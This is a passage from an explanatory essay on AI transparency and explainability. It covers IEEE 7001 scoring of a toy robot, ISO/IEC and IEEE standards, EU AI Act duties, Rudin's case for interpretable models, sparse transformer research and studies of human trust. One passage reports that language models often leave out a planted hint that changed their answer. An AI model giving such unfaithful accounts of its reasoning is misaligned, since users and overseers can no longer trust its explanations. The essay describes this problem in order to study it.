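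| Group | Level RoboTED reaches | Level nextVac requires of its cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | 2 |
| General public | 1 | 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A user manual alone would have been enough for RoboTED to comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to state only that a product complies, and want manufacturers to report the result for every group.

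### A good score for a black box

RoboTED's five scores do not depend on how its chatbot works. They are based on a manual, an online guide, a spoken announcement, a certificate with supporting documents, a log and a risk assessment, so the manufacturer could earn the same scores with scripted replies or a large language model.

A robot controlled by a neural network could probably also reach all the levels that nextVac requires. An engineer can build a simulation of the robot for certifiers and log each of its high-level decisions without knowing why the network makes them. The lawyers' scale depends on how the company keeps its records. The network would remain a black box even to someone who had the source code and the details of the training data.

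The network is an obstacle only at levels that require reasons, such as level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. The "what if" function at level 4 for users is easier in this respect, because a care robot could answer "what would you do if I fell down?" by running its network on a simulated fall and describing the result, even if nobody knew why the network reacted that way.

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought that both of these functions for users went beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today a language model can answer either question fluently, so a manufacturer can easily show that the function is present, but it is harder to show that the answers are honest. In the experiments with planted hints, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer, and an account that omits the real cause does not meet the standard's own definition of transparency. An assessor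 who presses the "why" button and gets a sensible reply would therefore also need to test whether the reply is faithful.

The drafters anticipated part of this problem. They discussed whether a plain log might be better than an explanation, because an explanation adds the system's interpretation of events and may introduce errors or bias. They also asked whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand its emergent behaviour, as may happen with a deep neural network. Winfield and colleagues leave that question open, but they say that such networks are a challenge to explainability "if not necessarily to transparency in general".

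Giving a black box a good score mostly seems to fit the standard's purpose. If RoboTED's arm trapped a child's finger, the investigator would need a record of what the sensors registered and when the motor ran, and understanding the network could not replace that record. Without it, the bear would deserve a 0 for investigators even if researchers had fully reverse-engineered the network. Winfield and colleagues add that assessing systems that learn is especially worthwhile when it exposes gaps in their transparency, and a row of low scores would do that.

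People can mistake a score for an assessment of the model. A parent who reads "complies with IEEE 7001" on the box could easily conclude that experts understand what the bear will tell their child, although the claim may rest on a manual. Reporting all five scores reduces this risk but does not remove it, because levels 1 and 2 for users concern the manual, not the chatbot.

### Explainability as the umbrella term

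The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission chose a different main term, "explainability", in ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification published in September 2025. According to its introduction, people discuss the same methods under the names of explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. Since regulations may use any of these terms, the specification groups the methods under one term so that readers can find them whichever term their regulator uses.

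Under its definition, an AI system is explainable if it enables "a given human audience" to understand why it behaves as it does. The audience may consist of experts, so this definition covers the engineer's use of LIME. A note adds that the methods need not produce explanations and may instead help people interpret the system themselves. A short decision tree printed on a card would qualify in this way.

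In March 2025, ISO/IEC circulated a draft whose list of terms separates several ideas that researchers often confuse. It gives "black box" two meanings. A closed box is a system from which people can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one whose criteria and decision process are not in an intelligible form. By these definitions, a five-question decision tree that a bank keeps secret is closed but not opaque, and ResNet is opaque even though anyone can download it.

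The draft has a separate entry for transparency, taken from an earlier standard on AI terminology. It defines a system as transparent if appropriate information about it reaches the relevant stakeholders. This resembles the definition in IEEE 7001, but the information can concern design goals or data sources and need not relate to the causes of any decision. Unlike IEEE 7001, the draft does not treat explainability as part of transparency.

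The draft also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale is the information a decision was based on. A justification is information that would be sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it was used. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of a missed payment, but the applicant's low income would also have been enough for a refusal on its own. "Your income is too low" is then a justification but not the rationale.

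According to the draft, an explanation may express either one. The bank's answer about income would therefore count as an explanation, and so might a language model's good argument for an answer it actually took from a hint. IEEE 7001 is stricter because it requires honest information relevant to the causes. The draft does include a measure that can catch some misleading explanations, called behavioural accuracy. It measures how well the decisions that an explanation leads people to expect match the decisions the system makes. An applicant who earned more and applied again, with the missed payment still on record, would discover the mismatch.

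TS 6254 describes methods and explains when they are suitable, but it doesn't set levels that systems must reach. IEEE 2894-2024, the *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar role. The association's board approved it in February 2024 (IEEE, 2024). It covers what explainable AI is, which types of method suit which applications, and how to evaluate the methods' performance. IEEE presents it as a blueprint for building, deploying and managing models that meet transparency and trustworthiness requirements.

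An engineer at the toy company could use either document to choose a method for explaining the chatbot's replies. The engineer could then use IEEE 7001 to check whether users, investigators and the other stakeholders get what they need, and to produce a score for the company to report, which the other two documents don't provide.

### A standard for calling a system explainable

IEEE has also been working on a standard for judging whether a system is explainable, as claimed. *Standard for XAI* (2021), which authorised the project as P2976, notes that many products are claimed to have explainable AI, but no standard provides a general method for classifying them. P2976 would set mandatory and optional requirements for recognising a method, algorithm, application or system as explainable, and would distinguish partial explainability from full or strong explainability. About 20 people expected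 to work on the standard and planned to finish it in July 2024.

They missed that date, and the authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2025. In October 2025, a committee of the standards association recommended modifying the authorisation and extending it to 31 December 2027 (IEEE SA, 2025). The new authorisation followed on 4 November. The project is now called IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its scope no longer mentions a machine-readable format for describing the requirements, which the original plan included. In June 2026 it had still not become a standard. The working group's IEEE-hosted calendar showed no upcoming meetings at the end of April.

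The scope leaves some difficult choices to the working group. It covers algorithms as well as finished systems, but Lipton's argument about size applies here. If decision trees as a class earned the label, the loan tree with 5,000 leaves would get it along with the one that fits on a card. The scope also doesn't name an audience, whereas TS 6254 defines explainability for a given audience and IEEE 7001 scores each group separately. A saliency map that a radiologist can use but a patient cannot would be hard to place on a single scale from partial to full. If the requirements don't test whether explanations are faithful to the model, a manufacturer could earn the label with explanations that are easy to follow but wrong.

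### Duties under European law

Manufacturers may ignore a standard unless a contract or law requires them to follow it, but the European Union's AI Act makes some forms of transparency legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers have had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and that generated content carries a machine-readable mark. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. The European Union's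 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives people whom a decision seriously affects a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not of the workings of the model. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 in *Article 113* applies to this right, but the right concerns only high-risk systems from the list of sensitive uses. The rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027, so the right's practical effect before then is uncertain.

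The regulation cites late standards as one reason for the postponement. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" but does not specify how a provider can show this. European standards bodies are still writing the documents meant to fill such gaps. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft with terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations that put AI systems on the market. A companion draft on logging, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

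## The general case for transparency and two objections to it

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. But people want transparency for several reasons, some of which require an understanding of the model and some of which require only good records.

### What people want transparency for

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a survey in *IEEE Access*, gives four reasons for seeking explanations. As *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) summarises them, they are to justify decisions, gain more control over a system, improve it and discover new knowledge. Zhang and colleagues group the reasons into reliability, ethics and law, and scientific use. IEEE 7001 was written to help people find out how and why systems go wrong, to make systems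 understandable to users, and to make accountability possible.

The last column of the table is an inference from what each purpose requires.

| Reason | Given by | What it mostly calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying decisions | Adadi and Berrada | The reasons for one decision, and a record of it |
| Controlling and improving the system | Adadi and Berrada | Understanding the model |
| Discovery and scientific use | Adadi and Berrada; Zhang and colleagues | Understanding the model |
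| Reliability | Zhang and colleagues | Understanding the model, and tests |
| Ethics and law | Zhang and colleagues | Statistics on outcomes, and the reasons for one decision |
| Finding out why systems fail | Winfield and colleagues | A log, then an understanding of the model |
| Being understood by users | Winfield and colleagues | A description of how the system behaves |
| Accountability | Winfield and colleagues | Records of what people decided |

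Scientific use depends on understanding the model, because a log can't reveal what a network has learned. Zhang and colleagues reason that a network which outperforms older models must have found knowledge that nobody had before, and that interpretation can bring it to light. (It may instead have found a quirk in the data, which is another reason to look.)

Accountability depends much more on records. If a bank's model has wrongly refused thousands of applicants, a court will want to know who approved it and what tests they had seen, which nobody could learn from the model itself. Investigating an accident takes both records and the reasons for the system's decisions, so the IEEE 7001 levels for investigators start with records and add the reasons later.

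*On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* points out that users who care mainly about safety may not need an explanation of the model, only to know when not to trust it. For example, the manufacturer of a diagnostic model could use test results to write a card warning nurses that the model is unreliable for children under two, without knowing why it fails. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* cites a similar view, that what counts as an explanation depends on why someone wants it.

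Adadi and Berrada also described explainable AI as necessary for steady progress in the field. Since 2018, AI has become far more capable while the best models have remained black boxes, so the case for understanding models must rest on the other reasons.

### The argument from incomplete goals

Reliability, control and part of ethics share an underlying argument, which builds on the view of Doshi-Velez and Kim that people need explanations when a formal goal leaves something out. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

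1. People cannot write down everything they want from the system as a score that a program can compute.
2. A good score therefore does not show that the system is fit for use.
3. If people can inspect the system's reasons, they can check them against the wishes that the score leaves out.
4. No other check would do this as well.
5. People must therefore be able to inspect the system's reasons before they rely on it.

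Doshi-Velez and Kim defend the first three steps but not the fourth. They call explanations one of the ways to make gaps in a goal visible, which supports using explanations but not requiring them.

The first step is true of many systems. Nobody can list every situation in which a driverless car might fail. A bank may want a fair model, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or the bank may overlook a bias it would have objected to. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Goals such as privacy and accuracy can also conflict, and people may have to settle the conflict case by case.

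Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish such gaps from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and take that into account, but they can't do the same for a goal that nobody has written down.

The first step does not always hold. For a machine that sorts letters by postcode, the share of letters sorted correctly measures almost everything the post office wants. Researchers have also turned some ideas of fairness and privacy into formal criteria, which they can measure without interpreting the model.

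The second step follows from the first, but a good score is still evidence, and experience with the system can provide evidence that the score leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. Their example is aircraft collision avoidance, where a mistake could kill hundreds of people, so they evidently think enough validation can replace explanation even when the stakes are high.

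The third step also requires that the reasons people inspect are the ones the model used, and that people notice when a reason is bad. Saliency maps and the reasons that language models write often don't meet the first condition. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites evidence that explanations can make users more confident without making their judgments more accurate.

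Even a faithful explanation and an attentive reader may not be enough. Leblanc gives fairness as an example. A bank can remove the applicant's sex from its model, but other features may carry the same information. Suppose a short decision tree includes part-time work as a feature. The reader can see exactly how the tree uses it, but not that most applicants who work part-time are women. The bank needs statistics to find that out. Leblanc concludes that interpretability yields "clarity, not a guarantee".

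### Whether thorough testing is enough

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because people could simply test the system more. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although researchers still do not agree on how it works. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs, because they knew from trials and experience what the drugs did. London concludes that for medical AI, too, careful validation of accuracy and reliability matters more than explanation.

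Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, write that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration usually want to know the biological mechanism behind a drug as well as the results of clinical tests. Regulators may well prefer drugs with a known mechanism, but this cannot be a strict condition, because they have approved drugs without one, such as lithium, when the evidence of benefit was good.

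London's comparison is therefore sound, but it sets a demanding standard for testing. In a clinical trial, researchers give patients the drug and observe the effects. Developers often test a machine-learning model by comparing its outputs with the answers in old records they kept out of training. This shows how well the model would have predicted past cases, but using the model may change the conditions that made its predictions correct.

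The best-known example comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

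Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but asthmatic patients appeared to be at lower risk in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Any test on records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. If a hospital had used a model that had learned this pattern to send asthmatics home, it would have withdrawn the care that made them look safe. The researchers decided against the neural network because it might have learned this pattern and others that no readable rule had exposed.

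A proper trial could have revealed the error, but only after some asthmatics had gone home and got worse. Reading the rule was quicker and harmed nobody. It worked because the reader knew enough medicine to find the rule suspicious. Nobody had looked inside the network, so the researchers rejected it for what they suspected it had learned.

Rare failures are another problem for testing. Suppose a system fails dangerously with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, an engineer needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 0.05:

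(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate just below that limit still means almost one dangerous failure a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use.

Drugs have the same problem. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about one patient in a thousand. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval and can withdraw them. London's comparison supports doing the same for AI, but the comparison is weakest where one failure would be catastrophic or where nobody would notice the failures.

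Rare failures can also be hard to find by inspecting the model. In a twenty-level decision tree for loan applications, a faulty question near the bottom might affect one applicant in a million, and a reader might have to check a million questions to find it. Inspection has a clear advantage over testing only if the model is small enough to read or engineers have a way to search it for faults.

### Rudin's case against the accuracy trade-off

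The pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy for readability when they preferred logistic regression, a simpler model, to a neural network. They scored each model by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. Many engineers regard such a loss as a normal consequence of transparency.

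In a 2019 article whose title begins "Stop explaining black box machine learning models", Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for problems with structured data and meaningful features. A bank's records of income, debt and missed payments are data of this kind, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

A restriction to readable models can never improve the best possible score on the training data, because every readable model was already available without the restriction. But the loss may be tiny, and a simpler model may do as well or better on new cases. Rudin's argument concerns the set of models that are almost as good as the best one:

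R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L is a model's error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error the engineer will accept. If the loan tree with 5,000 leaves is the best model and ε is one percentage point, the set includes the tree with 12 leaves, whose error is exactly one point higher. Rudin argues that many problems have a large set of nearly equally accurate models, and that a large set probably contains a readable one. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and Rudin and colleagues list the study of such sets among their ten open challenges.

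She also argues that readability can improve accuracy in practice. An engineer who can read a model notices mistakes in the data, corrects them and trains a better model. Comparing two models on a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit.

She does not accept explaining the black box as an alternative. Leblanc quotes her argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original. The argument is right about an explanation of everything the model does, but less convincing about an explanation of a single decision.

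Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Neither proposal requires anyone to accept a less accurate model.

The pneumonia problem itself later supported her. Caruana and colleagues returned to it in 2015 with a generalised additive model, whose usual form *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* gives as

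F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each function fᵢ depends on one feature, such as age, so a doctor can view it as a curve. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two features, so a doctor can view it as a heat map. On about 14,000 patients, the model scored roughly 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. It had also learned the misleading asthma pattern, but the doctors could see and remove it.

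Rudin's other well-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. She and her colleagues used machine learning to produce a short list of rules from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

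This is a good argument against paying for a secret tool. It is a weaker argument about accuracy in general, because the tool and the rules were both wrong about a third of the time, and a poor predictor is easy to match. The rules also treat young men differently from young women. Although transparency does not make this fair, it allows a defendant's lawyer to object to it.

### Recent comparisons on tables of data

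Newer results on tabular data mostly agree with Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that detect heart disease from survey answers. The readable model, an explainable boosting machine (a modern form of the additive model above), scored 0.8430, while four of the black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440.

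The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter. By this standard, the readable model was no worse than any of its nine competitors. It was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables, took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The result depends on which readable model an engineer chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on a range of datasets using macro F1, a score that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1. The black boxes were XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and an ordinary neural network. XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to obtain readable features.

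| Dataset | XGBoost | Ordinary neural network | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |

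XNNTab did about as well as the ordinary neural network on all six datasets, including the last two, where an engineer who tried only logistic regression would conclude that readable models perform much worse. It still trailed XGBoost on five of the six, and the gap of 0.064 on CO is too large to ignore. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) also reports that a network with a separate, readable effect for each feature performed about as well as its black-box counterpart.

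Readable models can take longer to train than opaque ones, even when they are equally accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for a small structure took much longer to train. Leblanc explains that such searches lead to difficult optimisation problems. The extra time would matter far more to a company that retrains thousands of models every night than to a bank that trains one model a year.

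An additive model is less readable than a short decision tree. A doctor can study each curve separately, but to follow one prediction they must read a value from every curve and heat map and add the values up. With forty features, this is tedious but possible.

### The price for language models

Rudin's argument about structured data does not extend to language models, whose inputs are word sequences of any length. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. One such design, the concept bottleneck, forces the model to base its answer on a list of concepts that people can name. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that this often reduces accuracy because the list may leave out information the task requires. Developers can add a second channel for the missing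 information, but then the answer depends partly on information outside the named concepts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network's own mechanism readable. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of twenty simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task.

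The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later component copied this information to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, as did ordinary models of similar capability. Understanding the mechanism led them to a failure that their original tests had not covered, which is what critics of London's position hope for.

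Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the lead author says that the clean circuits come "at a terrible cost". For a network of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model.

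Later work raised doubts about how much understanding this trade-off brings. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models and also found that they usually had smaller circuits, but some of those circuits were inaccurate descriptions of the model. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned such a task.

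In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only pairs of a man and a woman, then tested them on same-gender pairs. The full model was usually still right, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They had apparently selected the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's, which works only for mixed pairs. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. These experiments also switched off units by setting them to zero. Gao and colleagues had instead set them to their average value, which may give more faithful circuits.

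Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks in advance. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe where the removal changed the predictions, and tested each description on new text. In two sparse models, about 15 and 10 percent of the non-zero weights had a reliable description, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

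Other designs have smaller drawbacks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many units could be active at once, without restricting the weights. In their main model, a small network trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 units in one part of each layer could be active at each step. They had a language model describe what each of 100 units responds to, then use the description to predict whether the unit would be active on new text. These predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

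They trained 35 models and found that the prediction error L roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of active units. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error, and the formula implies that layers about 2.3 times as wide would bring it back down. This understates the full price, because a network with 64 active units is already sparse. The ordinary model that matched their main model's error had layers only an eighth as wide. Eight times the width is still a modest price compared with 100 to 1,000 times the computation, though nobody knows whether it would stay modest in a large model.

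The largest of these experiments is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it passes its internal activity through a layer of concepts, more than 33,000 of them named, just before choosing each word. The score for each possible word is then exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The layer accounts for about 4 percent of the parameters. Across models of different sizes, Guide Labs found that adding the layer had a small effect on how performance improved with computation, and that the loss in performance did not grow with scale.

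Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that a model can have such a layer and remain useful, but the gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differed in how much training they received.

Guide Labs gave up little for interpretability, but its approach offers a more limited kind of understanding than OpenAI sought. An engineer can see that the concept "legal contract" raised the score of a word, and can suppress the concept to change the output. But an ordinary neural network computes which concepts are present, and that computation remains opaque. Guide Labs' measure of how much of an output comes from concepts also counts unnamed concepts, so a high value does not mean that a person could put the reasons into words.

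Rudin's stricter rule would therefore rarely prohibit a black-box language model today, because it applies only when an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker rule would still require a developer to report how far a model like Steerling-8B falls short on the task.

Engineers may also be able to understand parts of ordinary models that have had no special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a language model's computations about as sparsely using its individual units as using features from sparse autoencoders. They used those units to trace circuits that affect the model's output. This approach avoids the loss in capability, but engineers still have to check that the model uses the circuits they find.

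## Whether transparency gives people good reason to trust a model

Winfield and colleagues write that transparency matters to users because it "both builds and calibrates confidence in the system". Building confidence is a different aim from calibrating it, because an explanation that calibrates confidence should make people trust a bad system less.

### Confidence, following advice and appropriate reliance

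Researchers use "trust" to mean at least three things. Suppose a loan officer works with a model that recommends approving or refusing each application. Asking the officer to rate their trust from 1 to 5 measures a feeling of confidence. Counting how often the officer's decision matches the recommendation measures how far the officer follows advice. A third meaning is appropriate reliance, which is following the recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this only if they know which recommendations were right.

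People's confidence in a model may not match how closely they follow it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People felt more confident in a simple model whose workings they could see than in a more complex black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. People may also follow a system without much confidence in it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they may accept its wrong answers by mistake, or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

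Only appropriate reliance can justify a demand for transparency. A bank could make the officer more confident in the model by giving it a more attractive screen, and could make the officer follow it by punishing disagreement. Neither measure involves an explanation, and both do harm when the model is wrong.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) say that a person trusts a model to do something specific, such as predict defaults correctly or treat applicants of all races alike, and accepts the risk that it will not. They call this specific thing a contract, and they consider a model trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is an attitude of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the model, so either can exist without the other.

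Trust is warranted, in their sense, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If the officer trusts the model just as much after engineers have secretly damaged it, the trust must come from something else, such as the attractive screen. The randomisation test for saliency maps uses the same logic, except that researchers damage the model to see whether the explanation changes, rather than people's trust.

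According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust will usually be appropriate, but trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, an officer who follows an accurate model because its screen is attractive makes good decisions for now, but will keep following the model if it gets worse.

### Explanations as evidence of reliability

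The argument that transparency leads to better trust is that explanations give people evidence of how reliable a system is, either in general or in a particular case, and that people can understand this evidence and act on it. Since people should rely on a system to the extent that it is reliable, those who see explanations should rely on it more appropriately than those who don't.

Few people would dispute that people should rely on a model only as far as it is reliable, but their own ability matters too. An officer who gets 95 percent of applications right should not usually defer to a model that gets 80 percent right, but might still follow it on the kinds of application where it is more accurate than the officer.

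Jacovi and Miller show how an explanation could provide such evidence. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, and an explanation showing that it is more accurate for some kinds of people than for others. Suppose it is right for 90 percent of employees and 10 percent of self-employed applicants, and the bank sees equal numbers of each. An officer who knows this can follow the recommendation for employees, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90 percent of the time. Statistics on past decisions could reveal the same pattern, though, so the example is a better argument for knowing when a model fails than for knowing how it works.

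Trust in a model is intrinsic when it comes from the model's reasoning, and extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour, such as its test results. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. London's comparison with aspirin and lithium implies that extrinsic trust is often enough.

Intrinsic trust can be hard to obtain because the user has to understand the model's real reasoning, which rules out unfaithful explanations, and that reasoning has to match the user's idea of good reasoning. Someone with no medical training can follow a short decision tree for diagnosing a disease and still not know whether its questions are the right ones.

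### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Explanations can also make people agree with a system more often without helping them judge it. Suppose the loan officer decides 100 applications with the help of a model that gets 80 of them right. Since there are only two possible decisions, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
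|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (out of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (out of 20) | 8 | 15 |
| Agreement with the model | 78 | 89 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 74 + 5 = 79 |

The explanations persuade the officer to agree with the model in four more cases where it is right and seven more where it is wrong. The officer therefore agrees with the model 11 more times but makes three fewer correct decisions. A bank that measured only agreement would think the explanations had worked.

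In general, let a be the share of recommendations that are right, r the share of right recommendations that the officer follows, and w the share of wrong ones that the officer follows. Then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Now consider an explanation that contains no useful evidence and simply makes the officer more inclined to agree, so that r and w both rise by the same amount d. Accuracy changes by

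a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

This is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a = 0.8 and d = 0.1, accuracy rises by six percentage points, even though the officer has become no better at telling good advice from bad. To show that people have learned anything from an explanation, researchers therefore need to know how r and w changed, as well as whether accuracy rose.

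### Picking the better network from its saliency maps

A 2017 IEEE conference paper on Grad-CAM, a method of making saliency maps, reports some evidence that people can use a network's explanations to judge how reliable it is. The study compared two image networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which scored about 79 and 69 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy.

Fifty-four online workers compared maps from the two networks, using only pictures that both had labelled correctly, so that they could not judge the networks by their labels. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale on which +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and +2 that it was clearly more reliable. The average rating favoured VGG-16, the better network, with both kinds of map. It was 1.00 for maps made by Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 for maps that combined Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

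A year later, Adebayo and colleagues published randomisation tests in which both kinds of map barely changed, which makes the result look less secure. The workers may therefore have responded to something other than what the networks had learned. VGG-16 and AlexNet also differ in structure, which may affect how their maps look. Researchers could settle this with Jacovi and Miller's test, by damaging VGG-16 while keeping its structure and seeing whether its ratings fall.

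Even if the ratings do reflect reliability, they come from comparing two networks. A doctor who already has a diagnostic system needs to know whether to believe its diagnosis of a particular patient, and no one in the experiment had to make that kind of judgment.

### A readable model whose mistakes people missed

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how people make decisions about single cases with a model they can read directly. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

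In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. This version was therefore the most interpretable by the standard of forward simulation. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature black box. They would have done better by following it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

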